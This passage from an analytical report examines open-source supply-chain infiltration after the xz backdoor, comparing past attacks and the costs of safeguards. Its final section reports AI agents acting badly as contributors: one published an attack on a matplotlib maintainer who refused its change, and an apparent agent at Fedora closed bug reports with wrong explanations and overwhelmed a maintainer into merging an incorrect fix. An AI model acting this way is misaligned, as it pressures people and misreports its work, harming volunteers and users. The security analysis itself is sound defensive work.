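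### The closest known cases

In 2018 someone called "right9ctrl" offered to help Dominic Tarr with event-stream, an npm package that many other packages used. Tarr made right9ctrl a contributor on GitHub and handed over full publishing rights on npm, according to Snyk's *A post mortem of the malicious event stream backdoor*. On 5 August another account published a harmless version of a package called flatmap-stream, and on 9 September right9ctrl made it a dependency of event-stream. A later version of flatmap-stream contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of one wallet app. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that its security team learned of this on 26 November, eleven weeks after right9ctrl added the dependency. npm then removed the bad versions and took over event-stream.

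Accounts differ on how much trust right9ctrl had earned. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* credits right9ctrl with a series of meaningful contributions. Tarr said that right9ctrl emailed him and asked to maintain the package, and that he gave it away because he had not used it for years and got nothing from it. If Snyk's order of events is right, the approach took about five weeks, compared with the 14 months Jia Tan waited for commit access. The event-stream handover looks more like a maintainer giving up a package he no longer wanted than a contributor gradually earning trust.

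The attempt on F-Droid, an open-source app store for Android, may not have been an attack. Risky Biz News' *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* reports that in June 2020 an unknown contributor offered a change to the store's search and pressed for months to have it merged, joined by other users. When the F-Droid developer Hans-Christoph Steiner audited the code, he found an SQL injection flaw, which lets text typed by a user run as a database command. The contributor deleted their account when the maintainers tried to review the change, and never gained any rights.

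Steiner wondered at the time whether the flaw was deliberate or just sloppy. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* reports that after the xz backdoor, he said it could have been deliberate. A former F-Droid contributor who read the discussion disagreed because one of the people asking for the merge had worked on F-Droid for a long time, another had a real history in other projects, and beginners often make this mistake.

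The third case came to light two weeks after the xz backdoor. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects such as Node.js, had received a series of similar emails under different names. They urged it to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities in a popular project and to make the sender a maintainer. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam wrote in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that nobody involved had received any access, and that the foundation had seen a similar pattern in two projects it did not host.

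Their alert, from 15 April 2024, compares these emails with Jia Tan's approach. But the senders had done little for the project, while Jia Tan sent useful patches for more than a year. It is much easier to refuse someone who asks to become a maintainer without having contributed much.

More recent cases of attackers abusing earned trust are hard to find. The *Supply-Chain Attack Compendium*, an online chronology, describes 29 attacks on open-source software between February and mid-May 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions an attacker who gained rights through good work. In the closest case from 2026, attackers inherited trust that earlier maintainers had earned in the Arch User Repository, a collection of packages that users of Arch Linux maintain for each other. *Идеальный open-source* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attackers took over abandoned packages there and published poisoned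 updates, and that Arch's developers had to switch off a popular feature in a hurry.

### Maintainers who turn

In January 2022 the developer of colors and faker, two widely used npm packages, sabotaged both. Programs that used colors printed nonsense in an endless loop. Two months later the maintainer of node-ipc, another npm package, protested against Russia's invasion of Ukraine by adding a package called peacenotwar. Some versions of node-ipc also overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. CNCF TAG Security lists both cases as sabotage in protest.

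For most of the time these two developers spent building long clean records, those records were real evidence of their intentions. Their intentions changed later, so a background check when they gained their rights would have found nothing. Nobody had promoted either of them, because they had started the packages themselves.

Protest is also easier to detect than an infiltrator's backdoor, because the protesters wanted people to notice and users quickly report an endless loop of nonsense. A maintainer who began secretly sabotaging a project, for money or under threat, would be much harder to tell apart from Jia Tan.

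### Stolen accounts

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, stole the access tokens that developers use to publish packages. It then used them to publish infected versions of each victim's other packages, which spread it to more developers. The *Compendium* describes a second version that hit hundreds of packages in November 2025 and a campaign in May 2026 that affected more than 170. In one part of the May campaign, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. An infiltrator who had to earn each project's trust could hardly reach that many.

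Some thefts are slower. In October 2026, a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the release files of a command-line tool from OVHcloud, a French hosting company. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers traced the account takeover back to March. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how a leaked key that nobody had revoked led to a malicious release of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI models.

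The theft most similar to event-stream involved arrayref, a small library that many Rust programs use. On 20 August 2026, a new version appeared from its maintainer's account with a malicious dependency, the first dependency in the library's ten-year history. Rust's security team believes someone had compromised the maintainer's computer or credentials, according to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack*. The attacker used the same method as right9ctrl, but the malicious version was available for only about 86 minutes. RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) reports 2,285 downloads.

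Attacks that use stolen credentials to publish releases generally seem to end quickly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 such incidents from 2018 to 2026. Their 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none of those with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days. The first backdoored xz release had been out for 34 days when Freund reported the backdoor.

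Two infiltrations are too few for a proper comparison, but an obvious reason for the difference is that a maintainer whose account has been stolen may notice a release they never made and tell everyone. An infiltrator uses their own account, so no other owner can raise the alarm, and they can answer worried users themselves, as Jia Tan did about Fedora's Valgrind errors.

### Shares by route

The largest recent collection of incidents is the least informative about infiltrators. In *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs*, Niloy (2026) gathered 999 incidents from 2018 to 2026 to test whether a language model could sort them into five categories, such as packages with misspelled names and attacks on automated build systems. There is no category for infiltrators or stolen accounts, so an attack like xz would have to go under something like "malicious builds". Each category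 holds between 18.5% and 22.4% of the incidents. Real attacks are unlikely to divide so evenly, so these shares probably reflect how Niloy collected the examples.

Santos-Grueiro's census of npm is more useful because it covers only packages that already had a history of clean releases. Between April 2023 and September 2026, attackers published malware in 1,654 of them. These compromises came from 33 incidents, of which 17 were waves that hit at least three packages in quick succession and 16 involved a single package.

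Someone who spent years gaining a project's trust would most likely appear among the 16. The census doesn't record how every attacker got in, and some of the 16 were probably thefts, so 16 is a rough upper limit on the number of infiltrators detected on npm in three and a half years. These cases make up about 1% of the packages but nearly half of the incidents. Each route's share of attacks therefore depends heavily on whether packages or incidents are counted, because a single worm can account for more packages than all other attacks combined.

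The *Compendium* lists 216 attacks, 142 of them on open-source software, and sorts them by where the malicious code went in. It places 155 at the distribution stage and 27 in the source code. Either category could include both attackers who earned trust and attackers who stole access.

The best figures for this question come from Valsorda, in *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*. Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, looked for every compromise of an existing project in those two years, found 18, and asked how each attacker first got in:

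| First way in | Cases |
|---|---|
| Phishing a maintainer | 5 |
| Exploiting an automated workflow that anyone can trigger | 5 |
| Leaked or stolen long-lived credentials | 2, plus 3 uncertain |
| Being handed control | 2, plus 1 uncertain |
| Reviving an expired domain or old username | 1 |
| Impersonating GitHub's update robot | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 18 because two cases appear twice. The workflows in the second row run with the project's privileges when a stranger opens a pull request or comments on one. A carelessly written workflow can let the stranger steal the project's keys before any maintainer reads the change.

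One of the two clear handovers was xz. In the other, the attacker bought control instead of earning trust, by purchasing the domain name and GitHub organisation of polyfill.io, a service that supplied code to websites. So earned trust accounts for 1 case in 18, or about 6%. With so few cases, that result is consistent with a true share anywhere from well under 1% to about 27%. The causes are also uncertain. In April 2026 Valsorda moved a chain of attacks that ended in a popular GitHub tool out of the handover row, because it had begun with an unsafe workflow.

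Valsorda left out packages that were malicious from the start, which are far more numerous. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) counts 4,456 reports of deliberately malicious code from 2017 to 2025, 99% of them in npm and PyPI. One main technique is giving a package a name that people might type by mistake. On one day in March 2024, attackers put nearly 200 such packages on PyPI. Including all packages that were malicious from the start would reduce the infiltrators' share to almost nothing, but an attacker who creates a fake package doesn't need any project's trust.

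### How well review catches a newcomer's bad change

Attack statistics leave out infiltrators who are caught early, so it would help to know how often reviewers catch them. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested this on the Linux kernel. Under false names, they sent patches that each seemed to fix a small problem but were meant to supply the missing conditions for a security flaw. They called these "hypocrite commits" and concluded that such attacks were feasible. By their account, they stepped in before any flawed patch could enter the code.

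The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, investigated in 2021 and judged code review more favourably. It traced five patches to the false names and reported that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid one. One patch that was meant to be faulty was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code.

Five patches are too few to show how reliable review is. The board also had 435 earlier patches from the university re-examined, nearly all of them sent in good faith, and found 39 that still needed fixing. Reviewers had missed those honest mistakes, and a saboteur's flaw can look just like one. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting where officials from US government agencies pointed out that an attacker could copy a textbook programming error and later call it an accident. One participant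 doubted that anybody was really reviewing open-source code.

Kernel developers objected to the study because the researchers had experimented on volunteers without their consent and wasted their time. The researchers said they were studying the review process, not the people, and the university's ethics board had decided that the work did not count as research on humans. In April 2021 a senior kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, stopped accepting patches from anyone at the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Repeating the experiment to get a larger sample would be hard, though maintainers could agree in advance to an unannounced test.

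It also tested only strangers, so it shows nothing about how closely reviewers read the work of a contributor they already trust.

### Does the ladder work, or do we see only the failures?

The small count could mean that promotion by merit mostly works. Projects have given rights to very many people, and almost none are known to have sought them in order to attack. For example, Jazzband's closing announcement reports no deliberate misuse by any of its 3,135 members. If other members would have noticed any abuse, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about one abuser per thousand members.

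Datasets of attacks may undercount abuses of earned trust because some go undetected. Freund found the xz backdoor because it was slow, and a developer found the one in event-stream after its code triggered an unexpected warning. A more careful attacker might have avoided both problems. The datasets also leave out infiltrators who are still behaving well, so Jia Tan would not have appeared in any of them in December 2023. Even failed attempts can go unreported for years. Steiner described the F-Droid case as a possible attack nearly four years after it happened, and only because xz had made people interested. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam thought that xz was probably not an isolated incident.

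If people discover only one successful infiltrator in ten, the two known cases imply about 20 in total. That would be alarming for the projects concerned, but still a tiny fraction of all maintainers. Nobody knows the discovery rate, so two known cases are consistent with either a handful of hidden ones or a few dozen.

The figures show that attackers have quicker ways in. A phishing email takes an afternoon to write, so most attackers have little reason to spend a year or more earning promotion to maintainer. The fact that few try is therefore weak evidence that the promotion process would stop them. If projects get better at protecting accounts and workflows, more attackers may decide that volunteering is worth the wait.

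## Which safeguards would have stopped the xz backdoor, and what do they cost?

Three of the proposed safeguards would each have stopped the xz backdoor as designed. Distributions could have built xz from the repository instead of the release archive, someone other than Jia Tan could have made the archive, or Debian and Fedora could have kept liblzma out of sshd. An attacker with two years to prepare could have adapted to any of these, but only by accepting a higher risk of discovery or a less valuable target.

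All three safeguards limit what one person can do. Others, such as identity checks, are used to assess the person who wants access. Hamer and colleagues describe a 2025 meeting of US officials at which the participant who doubted that anyone was reviewing open-source code concluded that users have to examine either who commits code or what they commit. Limiting what one person can do still works when maintainers have misjudged someone, as Collin did, but it requires a second person or a machine that the first person does not control.

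In the weeks after the disclosure, Lins and colleagues compared known defences with each stage of the attack, from building trust to using the backdoor. They call their conclusions preliminary and expect other attacks to remain possible even if projects adopt all their suggestions.

### Why signatures did not help

Both backdoored archives had genuine signatures because Jia Tan had release rights. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer's autumn 2025 audit of the package, points out that a valid signature proves only that some key signed the content.

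Lins and colleagues also recommend transparency logs, which are public lists of everything a project has released. A maintainer who finds a release in the log that they didn't make knows that someone has stolen their key. This check would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan was a maintainer and had made the 5.6.0 release.

Provenance records have the same weakness. They show who built a file, from what source and with which instructions. A record for 5.6.0 could have accurately listed Jia Tan, an authorised maintainer, as the builder. Such records would have helped only if they had to come from an automated service that builds from the repository, and if packagers had refused archives without them.

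Signatures and similar checks made the attack a little harder. Cox (2025), in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, notes that Debian records a fingerprint of each source file it uses, so the attacker could not quietly alter an existing version of xz and had to publish a new one. After the backdoor was discovered, people could tell Collin's releases from Jia Tan's because the two maintainers signed with separate keys.

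### A second reviewer for every change

A project can set GitHub to block any change to its main code until another authorised person approves it. Lins and colleagues list this rule among the standard defences. Jia Tan committed the malicious test files without a pull request, so the rule would have blocked them unless Collin approved them, but he could not have read the compressed data either. The altered build script never entered the repository, so nobody reviewing commits would have seen it.

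A one-person project has no second reviewer. *The 5×5—The XZ backdoor* (Bansal and Scott, 2024) is an Atlantic Council survey of five experts. One of them, Aeva Black of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends public review by peers but says that it works less well with only one or a few maintainers, many of whom are burnt out. By 2023 xz had two maintainers, but a strict rule requiring a second reviewer would have given Collin back the reviewing he was trying to reduce.

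The rule also creates a reviewer position that an attacker can fill. "Hans Jansen" had already contributed useful code to xz, and a project in urgent need of a second reviewer might have promoted that account. If one person was behind both "Hans Jansen" and "Jia Tan", they could then have approved their own changes.

Projects could share reviewers. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, a tool that checks a project's dependencies against audits by people the project trusts, so many users can rely on one careful audit. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes whole collections of software certified by human reviewers. This is still only a design, and somebody would have to pay the reviewers.

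Software could do part of the job. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that runs each new version of a program on generated inputs for ten minutes. Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of these kinds that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce from the same input.

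In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected backdoored commits 90% of the time and backdoored releases 83% of the time. It raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. These results are good, but the test included only 13 backdoored commits. Kokkonis and colleagues name three past attacks that Lily would probably have prevented, not including xz. Lily looks for backdoors by generating inputs, but the xz backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's private key, and Lily could not have guessed a valid signature.

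Large projects such as Kubernetes require a second person's approval, but many small ones have nobody to give it. Even in Debian, most packagers work alone, according to Optimized by Otto. The author has proposed that Debian encourage packagers to submit their changes for review, but review remains voluntary.

### Separate people for commits and releases

If Collin had built the archive for 5.6.0 on his own computer, it would have contained an ordinary copy of the build script, and the code in the test files would have gone unused. The two maintainers had worked this way at least once, for version 5.4.2.

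The attacker could have responded by putting the trigger in the repository, where Collin might have noticed it, or by waiting until Collin tired of making releases too. The separation would therefore have needed to be permanent. A commenter on LWN points out that if someone had checked only the new maintainer's first release, the attacker would have put the backdoor in the second.

*Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for dividing rights. It uses 106 reports on the xz, SolarWinds and Log4j incidents to match the attackers' techniques to 73 tasks that ten security frameworks recommend. Role-based access control, which means giving people only the rights their role needs, ranked first among those tasks. But the benefit depends on how a project defines its roles. At xz, a single "maintainer" role with both commit and release rights would have met the recommendation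 without stopping the attack.

Requiring two people to be available will sometimes delay an urgent fix. For projects with only one person, Lins and colleagues suggest letting the hosting service generate the archive automatically. Code in the repository would then determine what goes into the archive, and a maintainer who wanted to add something would have to change that code in public. They also suggest that GitHub mark files uploaded by hand as less trustworthy.

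This arrangement takes a few hours to set up and some care afterwards. Moving releases to an automated service hinders an infiltrator but may give outsiders a new target, because attackers also exploit automated workflows, as Valsorda found.

### Building from the repository

The script that triggered the backdoor was only in the release archive, so a distribution that built xz directly from the repository would have got a library without the backdoor. Debian developers argued about this within days of the disclosure. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat predicted that if Debian had used the repository, the attacker would have put the script there too. One reply was that more developers now build and test from the repository, so more people might have run into the problem.

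Readers on LWN had the same disagreement. mdeslaur (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, doubted that anyone would have noticed the malicious code in the repository, and thought the mismatch with the archive made it easier to spot. Another reader replied that the attacker could have committed the script and presumably left it out of the repository because a commit would be more visible.

The second view seems stronger. Collin regularly read and corrected Jia Tan's commits, so he would have been more likely to notice a strange build script there than in an archive he never opened. He might still have missed it, since the test files were in the repository for five weeks and nobody objected.

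Packagers could instead keep using archives and compare them with the repository, but the two legitimately differ a great deal. In xz 5.8.1, a clean release from 2025, the `configure` script alone adds 26,434 lines that are not in the repository. Optimized by Otto concludes that even a diligent packager with Debian's best tools could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor. The only clue in the altered file was a version number that was too high, and few people would have known the correct one.

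Building from the repository removes the need for that comparison, but packagers then have to generate the missing scripts. They may also lose the developer's signature and have to trust GitHub instead, because the archives GitHub generates automatically are unsigned. A few projects don't publish a repository. Lins and colleagues give the example of Postfix, a widely used mail server whose maintainer refuses to share code before releasing it.

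In 2024, Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only ten used the archive generated directly from the repository. The researchers could not identify the origin of nine, and the rest used separately prepared archives or another channel.

By autumn 2025, 93% of Debian's source packages had their packaging in git on Debian's own server, according to Optimized by Otto. But the files that Debian's packagers manage there can still include an archive imported from the original project. Debian does not require packagers to use git, and nothing guarantees that the repository matches what they uploaded. A newer service, tag2upload, lets packagers upload directly from git and is becoming more popular.

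### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if two people who compile the same source separately get exactly the same file. Cox explains that this is harder than it sounds, because details such as the time of the build or the computer's name can end up in the file. If a build is reproducible, anyone can check whether a published program comes from its stated source.

Rebuilding the Debian package from its source archive would not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the archive itself was malicious. Everyone who rebuilt it would have got the same backdoored library and confirmed each other's result. Lins and colleagues conclude that reproducibility does not help when the build starts from a compromised archive. Debian's experience supports this conclusion. Debian consistently builds more than 95% of its packages reproducibly, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible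 Builds at Scale?* (2025), but it still distributed the backdoor in its unstable and testing editions.

Julien Malka, whom OSnews quotes, believes that reproducible builds could have exposed the backdoor automatically. The two positions are compatible if someone builds the same version once from the archive and once from the repository, then compares the results. Only the build from the archive would have contained the backdoor. But the comparison would have had to take place inside a Debian or RPM package build, because the attacker's script did nothing elsewhere.

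An attacker who expected this check could have put the trigger in the repository, making the two builds identical again. Reproducible builds are therefore most useful when combined with a rule that the repository is the only accepted source.

### Rules for binary test files

Lins and colleagues would prefer projects to store the commands that create a test file instead of the file itself, and to run those commands before testing. A reader could then see what the file is supposed to contain. The LWN commenter similarly suggests asking a contributor where the file came from, how they made it, and whether the maintainer can make it again and get the same result. The commenter adds that overworked maintainers have trouble finding time for this sort of vetting.

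The rule fits xz badly because many of its test files are handmade, and the script to create one might be little more than a list of bytes. The attacker had also prepared for questions about how the test files were made by claiming that the replacement files of March 2024 would be easier to reproduce, and nobody checked that claim.

Banning binary test files would make the software worse. Debian runs its packages' tests on many kinds of processor, and Optimized by Otto argues for keeping the test data because it is useful. A less disruptive rule is to compile the program without access to the test folder and add the folder only when the tests begin. The attacker's script would then have found nothing to unpack. But the attacker could have used another file that people cannot read, such as one of the compiled translations in the archive (the German one in version 5.8.1 is 29,882 bytes long).

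These rules still appear to be suggestions. Neither Debian's policy nor GitHub's settings, as *Optimized by Otto* and Lins and colleagues describe them, requires anyone to explain a binary file.

### Sandboxing and fewer dependencies

A sandbox runs part of a program separately, with few permissions, so that malicious code in that part cannot interfere with the rest. Web browsers sandbox the code that displays pages, and Android sandboxes the code that decodes video. If liblzma had run in a sandbox, it could not have replaced the function that sshd uses to check keys.

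Lins and colleagues think that the slowdown would be manageable and that the main obstacle is developers' time. Every existing example needed a custom design, and they know of no general tool that could sandbox an ordinary library. A sandbox also cannot stop a decompression library from tampering with its output, so a malicious liblzma could still have altered the files it unpacked, including other software that a computer was about to install.

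Removing the dependency was much easier. Cox calls Debian's decision to link sshd to libsystemd "a key enabler" of the attack. The change that systemd accepted in March 2024 would have closed this route and required little work.

The attacker would still have controlled a library that much other software uses. Enyedi cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz directly or indirectly. Few of those would have offered such convenient access to servers, so cutting a dependency can make an attack less valuable without making the library safer.

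### Identity checks

The European Union's eIDAS rules let people prove their identity online across borders. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require this sort of proof when they promote someone to maintainer. "Jia Tan" was almost certainly a false name, so the attacker would have needed a real person's identity to pass.

Lins and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers could have stolen an identity document, deceived the authority that issues it, or bribed or threatened someone into lending theirs. A government would have had less trouble getting one, since it issues them and employs people who already have them. If a state was behind Jia Tan, an identity check would probably have delayed the attack by a few weeks.

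Identity checks would be more useful against a lone attacker, who would risk arrest. Lins and colleagues raise prosecution as a possible deterrent, though they note that the relevant laws are not usually applied to intelligence services. Identity checks would also make it harder for one person to run several accounts. This may be their best use, because a rule that two people must approve a change gives no protection if both accounts belong to the same person.

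Christopher Robinson, who chaired the Open Source Security Foundation's technical council, told Bansal and Scott that employers' controls, such as background and credit checks, are "not economically nor socially acceptable" among open-source developers. An unpaid maintainer would have to do the checking, and volunteers who need a pseudonym might leave. Lins and colleagues see a particular danger for people who work on privacy software. An intermediary could keep volunteers' names secret, as Friedman and Resnick proposed, but they would have to trust it.

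Some organisations now verify the identity of every maintainer of the open-source software they use, according to Hamer and colleagues' account of the 2025 meeting. Participants also discussed banning software if the authorities found inappropriate foreign influence. Others at the meeting called identity the antithesis of open source. They argued that users do not know who the developers are but can see everything about how they work, while the reverse is true of commercial software.

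Defense One (2025) reports on Strider, a company that looks for open-source contributors with direct ties to foreign adversaries. Such screening can find people who use their real names and list their real employers, but Jia Tan did neither, as far as anyone knows. Screening by country would also put many honest programmers under suspicion, and an attacker could claim to live somewhere else.

Black's gentler suggestion is to be wary of strangers who seem too eager for commit access. This is sensible advice for cases like the emails to the OpenJS Foundation. It would have helped Collin less, because other accounts made the public requests on Jia Tan's behalf.

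Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, combines both approaches. A small number of servers decide which computers belong to the network, and the community chooses their operators from people it knows personally. A majority must agree on each decision, so one infiltrator could do little alone. Lins and colleagues describe this as the opposite extreme from earning trust through contributions. This arrangement would be hard to repeat for thousands of small libraries whose maintainers have never met.

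### Paid maintainers

Paying Collin might have stopped the attack at the beginning, before he needed anyone's help. Lins and colleagues argue that maintainers with a secure income have more time for reviewing and less reason to hand sensitive jobs to people they cannot fully trust. Such maintainers would also be more expensive to bribe. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) calls the world's dependence on unpaid volunteers untenable and says very little is being done about it.

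Cox believes a relatively small investment in xz could have prevented the attack. Any attacker can outspend a project that has no money. Cox estimates that the attacker spent less than a million dollars on two years of a competent engineer's time, and perhaps another million on the backdoor itself. Secret access to most of the internet's Linux servers could have been worth billions.

He compares xz with OpenSSL before Heartbleed. OpenSSL received $2,000 a year in donations at the time, and researchers estimated that an audit costing about $100,000 would have found the Heartbleed flaw. The comparison works for accidental bugs, which stay in the code until someone finds them. An audit of xz in 2023 would probably have found nothing wrong, because Jia Tan had not yet committed any of the known malicious code.

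Michał Zalewski, a security researcher, argued soon after the disclosure that there was no easy fix. He thought professionals had probably carried out the attack, and that stopping foreign intelligence services was a job for government counterintelligence, not hobbyists. He also doubted that money would solve the staffing problem, because many small, important libraries are essentially finished and offer too little work to keep several people interested for years.

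Zalewski's second point fits xz, which needed occasional maintenance, so a full-time salary would have been hard to justify. But the same money could pay a few people to review changes and build releases for dozens of finished libraries, giving each library the second person it lacks. Counterintelligence agencies would have had to notice one helpful volunteer among millions, and there is no public sign that any government did.

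Funding would also have to reach the right person. A company that decided in late 2023 to support xz's maintainers might well have paid Jia Tan, who was doing much of the routine work. An attacker could also offer a maintainer free help from a supposed employee.

The experts in Bansal and Scott's survey broadly agreed that maintainers need more support. But Fiona Krakenbürger, co-founder of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on open-source infrastructure, warned that money alone would not solve the problem. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, warned of either "performative security theater" or an excessive crackdown, both of which he thought would alienate volunteers. He preferred to expand the community experiments that the German fund had already paid for.

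Most open-source maintainers are still unpaid. The Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software* recommends that companies using open source contribute code, fund awards or employ maintainers. Hamer, Hines and their co-authors found that none of the ten major security frameworks they examined included a task for keeping open-source projects sustainable, so a company could follow every recommendation in them and still depend on a maintainer like Collin.

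### The safeguards compared

A project with one maintainer would probably get the most protection for the effort if a machine built its release archives from the repository and distributions accepted only those archives. Neither step requires the maintainer to find a trustworthy colleague or judge whether a helpful stranger is sincere.

| Safeguard | Type | What it would have blocked at xz | What the attacker could have done instead | Main cost | Adoption by 2026 |
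|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and provenance records | Confirms who made a release | Nothing, because Jia Tan was authorised | No change needed | Managing keys | Signatures common |
| Second reviewer | Limits power | Direct commit of the test files | Asked Collin to approve them, or supplied a false reviewer | Another trusted person's time | Normal in some large projects, impossible in many small ones |
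| Separate committer and releaser | Limits power | The altered script in the archive | Hidden the trigger in the repository | Slower releases, or an automated service to secure | Many packages have only one publisher |
| Building from the repository | Limits power | The altered script in the archive | Hidden the trigger in the repository | Extra work for packagers, sometimes no developer's signature | 10 of about 61 Debian packages in 2024; tools improving |
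| Reproducible builds | Limits power | Nothing alone; the backdoor if someone also built from the repository | Hidden the trigger in the repository | Removing accidental differences between builds | Over 95% of Debian packages |
| Rules for binary test files | Limits power | Possibly the hidden code | Used another unreadable file | Time to question contributors and regenerate files | Mostly a suggestion |
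| Sandboxing | Limits power | Interference with sshd | Altered the files that xz unpacks | Custom design for each program | Browsers and Android, rarely small libraries |
| Fewer dependencies | Limits power | The route into sshd | Attacked other software that uses xz | Usually small | systemd made the relevant change in March 2024 |
| Identity checks | Judges the person | The false name | Used a real person's identity | Loss of privacy and of some volunteers | Debian, the Linux kernel and some users of open source |
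| Paid maintainers | Gives maintainers time for both | Possibly the handover to Jia Tan | Offered free help anyway, or taken the money | Salaries, and deciding whom to pay | Most maintainers still unpaid |

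## What have AI agents done as contributors, and how have projects responded?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps, such as writing code, running tests and opening a pull request. In 2026 agents became ordinary contributors to software. GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September that were first drafted by agents, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. Many of these probably came from programmers using an agent on their own or their employer's code, so the count doesn't show how many agents are writing to volunteers they have never dealt with.

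Four events from 2026 show what can happen when they do. In one, an agent built a short record and used it as a reference. In another, a suspected agent used an established contributor's account and so relied on that person's record. The agents in the other two had no record with the projects they approached.

### "Kai Gritun" and the merged pull requests

In February 2026 the security vendor Socket described "Kai Gritun", a GitHub account run by an AI agent. In two weeks the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. Maintainers merged some, and the agent then cited those as credentials when it offered its help elsewhere.

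This agent had earned its record, in the sense that real maintainers had accepted real changes. It had also done so much faster than Jia Tan, who had only four patches in xz Utils after six months. But its 103 pull requests were spread across 95 repositories, barely more than one each, so hardly anyone saw how it responded to criticism over time or whether it came back to fix something it had broken. Even if maintainers had merged all 103 and would have noticed any fault, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its fault rate at about 3%. That would be a respectable figure for competence, but it wouldn't measure the intentions of the person running the agent.

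A list of merged changes in well-known projects would not have much impressed Apache or Kubernetes, because their procedures depend on colleagues who have worked with the candidate on the same project. It might impress a tired maintainer working alone, since it looks like a good reference and takes a minute to check.

Socket did not report anything malicious in the changes. It sells protection against malicious packages, so it has an interest in the subject, but the number of pull requests is public and easy to count. The small amount of effort involved is more worrying. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers' dues deter cheats only because starting again under a new name takes a lot of effort. If an agent can do the early part of that work in a fortnight, an attacker who loses one name can prepare several others at the same time.

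### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Also in February, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project wanted a person who understood the change to be involved. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh and accusing him of gatekeeping.

The agent had no track record in matplotlib, and the project refused its change regardless of the code's quality. The agent complained that a maintainer was blocking useful work, much as "Jigar Kumar" had complained about Collin in 2022. Shambaugh wrote publicly about the episode, and the complaint did not get the change merged.

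Outsiders can't easily tell how far the person running the agent had encouraged the post. This may not matter much to a maintainer. Refusing a stranger's patch used to risk an angry comment, and now an agent can also publish an essay about the maintainer's character within hours, under their full name, where a future employer might find it. A maintainer who expects that has a small extra reason to accept a doubtful change. Collin had neither the other maintainers nor the stated policy that Shambaugh could point to.

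### A contributor's account at Fedora

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, wrote to a contributor and copied two of the project's mailing lists. Williamson had reviewed the contributor's history in Bugzilla, Fedora's bug tracker, and concluded that "some kind of agentic AI system" was operating the account without supervision.

It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports Williamson's finding that the account had assigned itself many bug reports for packages it did not maintain. It closed some reports after submitting or merging a fix in the original project, but before the fix had reached Fedora's users. It dismissed others as not being bugs, with comments that either repeated the report or gave a plausible but wrong explanation.

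The most serious case involved Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora on a computer. The account proposed an incorrect fix. When a maintainer objected, it kept replying with more generated text until the maintainer merged the change. Williamson called this "overwhelming the maintainer into merging the fix", as Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. Anaconda's developers later reverted it, but they had already released two related changes in version 45.5. One maintainer suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution.

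The account's owner denied any involvement with the agent and replied that someone had stolen the credentials. Williamson then advised people to treat everything the account had done with suspicion. Neither Borisov nor It's FOSS gives evidence that confirms or rules out the theft. A thief would have no obvious reason to tidy up bug reports, though someone might have been testing an agent or trying to make a stolen account look busier.

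Whoever was responsible, people at Fedora knew the name on the account, which may explain why it could reassign and close so many reports before anyone went through its history. It is less clear that the account's record helped with Anaconda, where persistence seems to have been enough. Kumar sent six messages in about two months to pressure Collin, whereas an agent can answer every objection within a minute, at any hour. A volunteer who wants to evaluate each answer has to spend an evening on it.

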